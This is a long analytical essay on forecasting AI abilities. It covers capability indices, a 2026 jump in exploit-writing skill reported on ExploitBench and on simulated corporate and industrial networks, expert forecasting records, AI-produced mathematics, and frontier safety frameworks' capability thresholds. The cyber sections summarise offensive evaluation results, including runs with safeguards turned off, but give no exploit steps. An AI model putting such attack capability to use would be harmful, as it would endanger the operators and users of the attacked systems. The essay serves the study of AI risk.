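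The index is less useful for comparing leading models. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, and a difference of 0.2 doubles the predicted horizon. The index is more useful over longer periods. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a horizon of about 38 hours for November 2026, very close to the working week that press reports gave for the best models that month. Their forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, but the range is 2.6 to 30 weeks, because the horizon grows exponentially with capability and small errors in capability therefore become large errors in time.

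For individual benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained an average of 81% of the variation. Its large errors tended to occur where developers had specialised, as with Claude on software repair. In such cases the specific ability is more advanced than the model's other abilities, so a general measure gives too little warning of it. The index probably also overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, since most models still score near zero on them. A forecast based on it could therefore predict success on a new, hard test later than it actually happens.

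*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the pattern of models' successes and failures to estimate how long tasks take people, without timing anyone on each new task. By this measure, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every six months, a slower pace than METR has recently reported.

Outsiders also lack the data to check most of these relationships. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found only seven systems with both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. None of the 35 audited systems with published parameters had a time horizon, and none of the closed systems from 2026 had a computing estimate. The measures also change. When METR revised its test, a tenfold difference between two models became roughly 16-fold.

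### No forecast without a test

Each method can predict only an ability that somebody has already named, because it relies on test scores, written solutions, training examples or passages about the subject. An unusually fast rise in a general index might give developers a reason to look for new abilities, but they would not know from the index which ones to look for.

Researchers can forecast an ability this way only after somebody has named it and written a test for it, but they may then need to test only a few models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as their full set of 47. A team that thought of a new dangerous task could test a dozen published models and, if some had begun to succeed, estimate how stronger ones would do.

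## Software exploitation in 2026: an ability its developer says it did not train

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at breaking into software. Largely for that reason, the company released it only to organisations that maintain important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have this ability, which they attributed to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, this is the clearest real case so far of general progress producing a dangerous specific ability as a by-product.

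A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's own instructions on someone else's computer. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills. Someone can find a flaw that crashes a program without knowing how to take the program over.

### From two working exploits to 181

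Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Firefox's next version fixed them. Opus turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

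They also ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst failure in each run from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each caused at most about 275 failures in grades 1 and 2, one in grade 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 in grades 1 and 2, a handful in grades 3 and 4, and ten in grade 5, each in a separate program with the latest security fixes.

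These were Anthropic's tests of its own model, but university researchers soon released two harder benchmarks of exploit writing. Anthropic ran Claude models on both, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws: successful attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: programs fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
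| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited within two hours, of 898 | 15 | 157 |

All-or-nothing scoring makes the change look more sudden, but it accounts for only part of the change. If each Firefox experiment had 300 attempts, success rose from 0.7% to 60%. If an exploit takes 20 independent steps, success per step then rose from 78% to 97.5%, so errors became about nine times rarer. The factor is similar for 10 or 50 steps.

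ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards using them. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser engine's main internal barrier. So Opus 4.6 had already started to improve at exploit writing while its success rate was still close to zero. Nobody could have seen this on ExploitBench at the time because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

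### Whether Anthropic trained the ability

The word "explicitly" leaves open how much security training the model received. Anthropic may have used no security tasks in training. Or it may have trained the model to find and fix flaws without ever rewarding it for exploiting them, or included a few attack exercises without expecting this level of skill. In the model's system card, Anthropic lists the broad sources of the training data and mentions "substantial post-training", but the card's account of training doesn't list the tasks used for reinforcement learning.

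One conjecture, made without inside knowledge, is that Anthropic did train the model directly on cyberattacks, and that this explains most of the leap. Attacking software is close to ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the systems for training coding agents, and could have turned its own safety tests into training exercises. Large gains in one area also usually come from training aimed at that area, and the model's gains were largest in cybersecurity, substantial in software repair and smaller in most other areas.

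The first part of this argument shows only that Anthropic could have trained this ability, as could any other leading developer. The uneven gains are better evidence, but general progress could also produce them, because the same drop in errors can raise success far more on long tasks than on short ones.

Controlled experiments give the conjecture some support, because training on one kind of task has usually brought only modest gains on another. When Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on office work, its success at software repair rose by about six points, far less than the change on Firefox. But office work is much further from programming than exploiting a flaw is from fixing one, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and fixing flaws.

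A developer could easily train part of this ability without meaning to teach a model to attack anything. For example, it might reward a coding agent for proving that a bug is real by making the program crash. The agent would then be practising the first half of exploit writing. "We did not explicitly train this" would be accurate, but the result would be less surprising than it sounds.

Results from other companies don't show whether this ability came from general improvements or direct training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a similar level, and that the institute sees cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of gains in autonomy and programming. The similar results could come from both companies improving those general skills, or from both training their models on cyberattacks because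 the task suits reinforcement learning so well.

If direct training mattered more than model size, developers of smaller models should be able to catch up quickly. According to The Decoder, by the summer the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading ones on one of the institute's simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, for example, performed close to Claude Opus 4.5. This lag is slight evidence that direct training isn't enough to catch up quickly, unless these developers hadn't tried it.

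Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing what kinds of task it used in reinforcement learning, what share involved security, and whether any rewarded a crash, a break-in or the theft of a hidden file. Exploit-writing scores from before and after each kind of training would help even more, and Anthropic could get them by testing the versions of its models that it saves as training proceeds. If the scores rose during training on ordinary coding tasks, before any security tasks, Anthropic's explanation would be right. An outside auditor could check this without publishing anything useful to attackers or competitors.

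### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one scale, using a version of the method behind the ECI. The best models' scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

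Some people had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Another is that both models scored near the maximum on many existing benchmarks. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

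Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend in general ability. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the earlier period ends. This fits the company's explanation, because an unusual gain in general ability should bring unusual gains in whatever depends on it. But the evidence is weak. The margin of error for Mythos Preview is large, a different choice of benchmarks could change the result, and some of the index's hundreds of mostly internal tests may measure security skills.

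How surprising this was depends on which trend people had in mind. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute says it is unclear whether these results mark the start of a faster trend. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discussed the same two models under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend".

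Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that METR's doubling time for software engineering in general was about 4.2 months since late 2024. Security and programming skills had therefore been improving at almost the same rate, as they would if one depended on the other. The two measures overlap a little, though, because METR's tasks include some on cybersecurity.

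In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at security than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. An improvement as large as Mythos Preview's would have been a strong sign of a new trend.

### The less certain gain in finding flaws

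The flaws Mythos Preview found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested video programs in the world. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

But those organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic offered partners in its defensive programme up to $100 million in free use of its models. If an older model finds a serious flaw in 1% of runs and a new one does so in 2%, switching models doubles the number of flaws found. An organisation that also makes five times as many runs will find ten times as many flaws. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the oldest flaw cost under $50, but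 nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

The open-source test is more informative on this point because every model got one run at each of the 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many mild failures as the earlier models. That suggests it improved at finding flaws, though much less than at exploiting them. The test is still an imperfect measure, because a model that is better at making programs crash will score higher even if it notices no more flaws.

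The most sceptical report comes from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. That may be true, but curl is a poor test for comparing older and newer models. If the earlier tools had removed nearly all the flaws that could be found, even a far better model would have found very few. A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same budget to search code that no AI had searched before.

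Mythos Preview may have saved people more work in checking suspected flaws than in finding them. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, so when a model can write one, people spend less time on false alarms. Security contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

### What testers had foreseen

This kind of ability was foreseen, but the timing and size of the gains were surprising. The AI Security Institute has tracked AI cyber skills since 2023, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first questioned chatbots, then used puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Anthropic had also been running its own security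 tests.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The statement accurately described that model, but it was already out of date as a guide to what AI could do in general, because the company's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

### Attacks on simulated networks

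Expert puzzles test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A range called The Last Ones represents a small company with weak defences. An attack on it takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, completed later in the year, represents a company with much stronger security. The table shows how many attempts succeeded completely.

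| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | not reported | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | not reported | 11 of 11 |
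| GPT-6.2 Astra | not reported | not reported | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the early Mythos Preview completed 22. The difference looks smaller by that measure, and anyone tracking the average would have seen that full success was getting closer. With only ten attempts each, luck could also explain much of the difference between three successes and six.

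The results depend heavily on how long a model may work. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. According to The Decoder, the performance of an old model such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply past a million tokens. Stopping every model at a million tokens would therefore have hidden most of the difference between the new models and the old ones. A full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

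The AI Security Institute deliberately left a way in for models to find in its earlier cyber ranges, but not in Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

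Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies', so there was less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

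The change from no successes to success in every run also probably overstates GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The twelve runs on one network were all attempts at the same task, and models often succeed or fail at a given task nearly every time, as METR's repeated runs showed. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better idea of the difference because it compared the same two models on a wider range of tasks. The models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol. On medium ones it was 30% compared with 15%, and on hard ones 39% compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. On CyScenarioBench, the success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6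 Astra. These are large gains for one generation, but someone who had seen only Sol's results could have imagined them.

According to Thesis9, the institute also saw both Astra models carry out "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its ranges before. It had expected models to get better at breaking into networks, but apparently not in this way.

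These later results are weaker evidence than the April ones on whether the ability arises without training. By then every developer knew how valuable security skills were, and OpenAI had a version of its model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-6 Astra's skill came from training on security.

### What general progress contributed

Anthropic's explanation and the direct-training conjecture have more in common than they seem to, because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward, and models could already produce a few working exploits. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated as poor at exploits, succeeded perhaps once in 150 attempts. At that rate, a hundred attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, which is enough to begin training.

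So general gains had made models capable of learning to write exploits from a fairly short course of training, whether or not Anthropic gave Mythos Preview that training. This matters more to a forecaster than what Anthropic meant by "explicitly". A company that builds better coding agents should expect that they can already attack software or are close to being able to. If they are only close, people who can train a model further may be able to teach it the rest themselves.

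The same gains would not necessarily bring dangerous abilities in more distant subjects. In a "deep" world, where one ability governs everything, Mythos Preview should have improved sharply in biology too. Anthropic judged it more capable than earlier models on chemical and biological weapons, but "effectively similar" for its overall risk assessment. This is a judgement about risk, not a test score, but Anthropic could hardly have used those words for an improvement as large as the one on Firefox.

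## How people's forecasts of new abilities have fared

People who know a field can forecast an ability without fitting a curve, by judging when a model will win a medal or pass an exam. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts and later compared them with what happened. These records are better evidence than the surprise people express afterwards, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

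### Forecasts several years ahead

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes one of the earliest forecasting contests. In 2021, paid forecasters predicted progress on benchmarks including MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events. The tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 that now have answers.

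The Forecasting Research Institute later collected forecasts of more specific abilities. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would reach several levels of skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives forecasts about science from the institute's regular panel, which included 277 experts.

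| Ability | Who forecast it | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving competition problems (MATH) | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 52% correct by 2025 | 50% in 2022 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| Matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test | Biosecurity study, 2025 | Mostly after 2030 | By April 2025 |
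| Solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or helping substantially | LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

All four abilities came earlier than forecast. The virology test covers experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team on it within months of the survey, and had already done so by the time the institute published the experts' predicted dates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on this test.

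The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A straight line between the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, eleven years after the event. But one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so this miss alone is weak evidence of bad judgement. Some forecasters also gave low figures because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears, which is unrelated to AI ability.

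The tournament also had questions about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Superforecasters had given the results on these three tests and the olympiad medal an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models were improving in general would have been wrong about all four, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

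The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts for the next year

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores models would reach by the end of 2025.

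| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began, or soon after | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

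The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too cautious on two. Their largest error was on security, and their written reasons suggest that part of it came from predicting what companies would report rather than what models could do. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny.

These forecasters were not typical of the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That half was about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

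Steinhardt's own record also suggests that benchmark scores can be forecast reasonably well a year ahead. In July 2022, shortly after the surprise on MATH, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the best scores in June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile, meaning that Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th. Both forecasts were about as good as can be expected.

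One reason for the difference is that errors about the pace of progress compound. Suppose one forecaster thinks the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, and another thinks it doubles every four. Their predictions differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 86 after five. Another reason is that all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey already had scores well above zero, so the forecasters only had to judge how far the scores would continue to rise. Forecasters in 2022 had no existing trend in olympiad medals to extend.

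Forecasters who expect rapid progress can also overestimate it. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed they had predicted.

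### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the 2025 survey's median forecast was within a point of the true FrontierMath score. But the forecast gave little warning that an AI system would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within nine months of the end of that year.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got full marks. By then, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

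The Millennium problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI released an AI-written proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive, though "not without controversy".

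The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, with as many as 10,000 copies working at once and exchanging 2.7 million messages. The copies produced the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases. Each took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. So the willingness to spend millions can't explain these results,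 although it may explain the timing of the Navier–Stokes proof.

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the width on each side. The number theorist Frank Calegari described this as an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, resolved the hypothesis itself on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

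djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. This is a better measure of the wave than any list of striking proofs, because the ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI happened to solve.

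### General-purpose models or mathematical specialists

The wave is evidence about general progress only if general-purpose models produced it. In 2024, Google DeepMind narrowly missed an olympiad gold with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two systems built for mathematics. It won gold the next year with an advanced version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. The Claude models behind the Riemann proof also belong to a general-purpose family.

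OpenAI's system is harder to classify. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement. Companies normally use "frontier model" for their most capable general models, but the term doesn't show how much of the training was in mathematics. OpenAI did say that the model was significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time.

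Public models give clearer evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, solved an open problem that Paul Erdős had posed about whole numbers. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, greatly admired the solution. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check.

But developers train their general-purpose models heavily in mathematics, so the wave is better described as a trained ability that went much further than people expected. Developers may not have trained the models to move from contest problems, which have known solutions, to questions that nobody had answered.

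### Who expected the wave

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the forecast that came closest to the actual date. In January 2025, he said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. A rival company's system produced a proof 20 months after his statement. Many of the LEAP forecasters who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis's statement, and a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of success by 2030.

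Forecasters who gave low probabilities often pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others argued that language models could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such problems need. The October results are mixed evidence on this. The paper on the zeros of zeta describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By contrast, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for years, "invents a completely new bizarre code". (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the remark. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is intractable.)

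OpenAI's own staff were also surprised. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said of the six Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The model solved one, so they were right about the other five. Brown's team was better placed than most forecasters because it could already use the model, which had been in training since late August, and had to predict only four days ahead.

OpenAI also acted on outside information. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that it began work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and because its internal model had made a "step change". Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents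 saw none of the pair's work before it became public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even a rumour that a problem is within reach makes it more attractive to spend millions on it, which nobody could have predicted from benchmark scores.

### Abilities that came late

General progress has also not produced some abilities that people expected. The best-measured case comes from biology, where a non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

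Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other. Numbers this small can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, but they do rule out anything near 27%. The forecasters also expected too much of novices who had only the internet, so part of their error was unrelated to AI. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner.

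This trial took place within months of o3 matching the best team on the virology test. Both results can hold because a model can give good answers about a failed experiment without enabling a beginner to carry out an experiment. A forecaster who predicted the test score correctly and inferred from it that the model would help beginners in practice would have been wrong.

Forecasters in the 2025 survey made the opposite mistake. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, partly because they doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI did raise the rating. Its later models may have been more useful than the ones in the trial, but the rating is also a judgement about risk, whereas the trial measured how many people finished the work.

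Everyday organisation has lagged as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published ten forecasts for the year. In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by December and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. By mid-August, models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest olympiad problem. Cotra also thought they had done the harder mathematical task, writing a paper good enough for a top journal, "in spirit". But it was unclear whether an agent could organise a birthday party for 20 children, and none had come close to organising a wedding.

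The writing part of the mathematical task was in doubt because several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their results well enough. Moshkovitz made the same complaint about the Unique Games paper, saying it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. So even within mathematics, the ability to explain proofs has lagged behind the ability to find them.

The difference may come from what developers can reward. A program can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a reader will understand the explanation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable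 and open-ended tasks.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Anyone can check whether a cell culture has survived, but the novices still got no measurable help. They probably struggled with handling the cells and equipment, which a model can describe but can't do for them.

### Errors of kind, date and size

Forecasters in these records had thought of olympiad medals, Millennium problems and help with virology, but got the timing wrong or misjudged how much models would improve. These records aren't evidence that people foresee every kind of ability, because contests, like statistical forecasts, cover only abilities that someone has already named.

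The choice of questions also affects the errors. Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier than average for AI. Organisers need such tasks so that people can agree on whether a forecast came true. Contests therefore probably include too many questions about the tasks on which models improve fastest, making forecasters look more cautious than they would on a more representative sample.

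Retelling also biases the record, because people remember the forecasts that failed badly, such as the 2.3% chance given to olympiad gold, and forget that the median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. Checking every forecast on a list corrects for this. If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI systems should complete about five of the ten tasks on her list by the end of 2026. By August, they had clearly completed two, had completed a third in spirit, and had probably completed a fourth, which was to make a simple computer game from a one-paragraph request. Cotra judged that progress across the list was running 30–50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Her forecasts were therefore too slow, but by much less than the mathematical results alone suggest.

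In mathematics, too, knowing the overall success rate would have given little idea of which problems the model would succeed on. OpenAI's October release contained 372 successes, but the model had made no publishable progress on roughly nine-tenths of the problems it tried, and the Unique Games Conjecture would not have been an obvious guess for one of the successes.

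## Judging risk when the list of abilities is incomplete

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone knows everything it can do. They usually name a dangerous ability and set a capability threshold, which is the level of that ability that would call for stronger protection. They then test each model for the ability and add safeguards if a model comes close to the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview from METR, counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

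### One framework, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For cyberattacks, the process works like this:

1. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and define the threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.
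2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, testers run "early warning evaluations". They try to give the model the agent software and computing time that outsiders are likely to give it.
3. They compare the results with an alert threshold. The company aims to set this low enough that it trips before a model could reach the critical level between one full assessment and the next.
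4. If the alert trips, experts judge how close the model is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. This may include better protection against theft of the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its users. If the experts think the critical level is still distant, the company may change the alert threshold instead.
5. For a model at the critical level, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Managers have to accept it before the model goes to outside users.
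6. After release, the company watches for incidents. It checks each later version's scores on general benchmarks, and repeats the full assessment if the version has improved enough to undermine the original decision.

The critical level describes harm in the world, which no test measures directly, so someone has to judge what a score on a simulated network implies for real hospitals and power stations. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

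### What the lists leave out

Under this framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable to release, because it should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. That inference can fail if the list omits a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for further areas of risk, but it can't write a threshold for a danger it hasn't foreseen.

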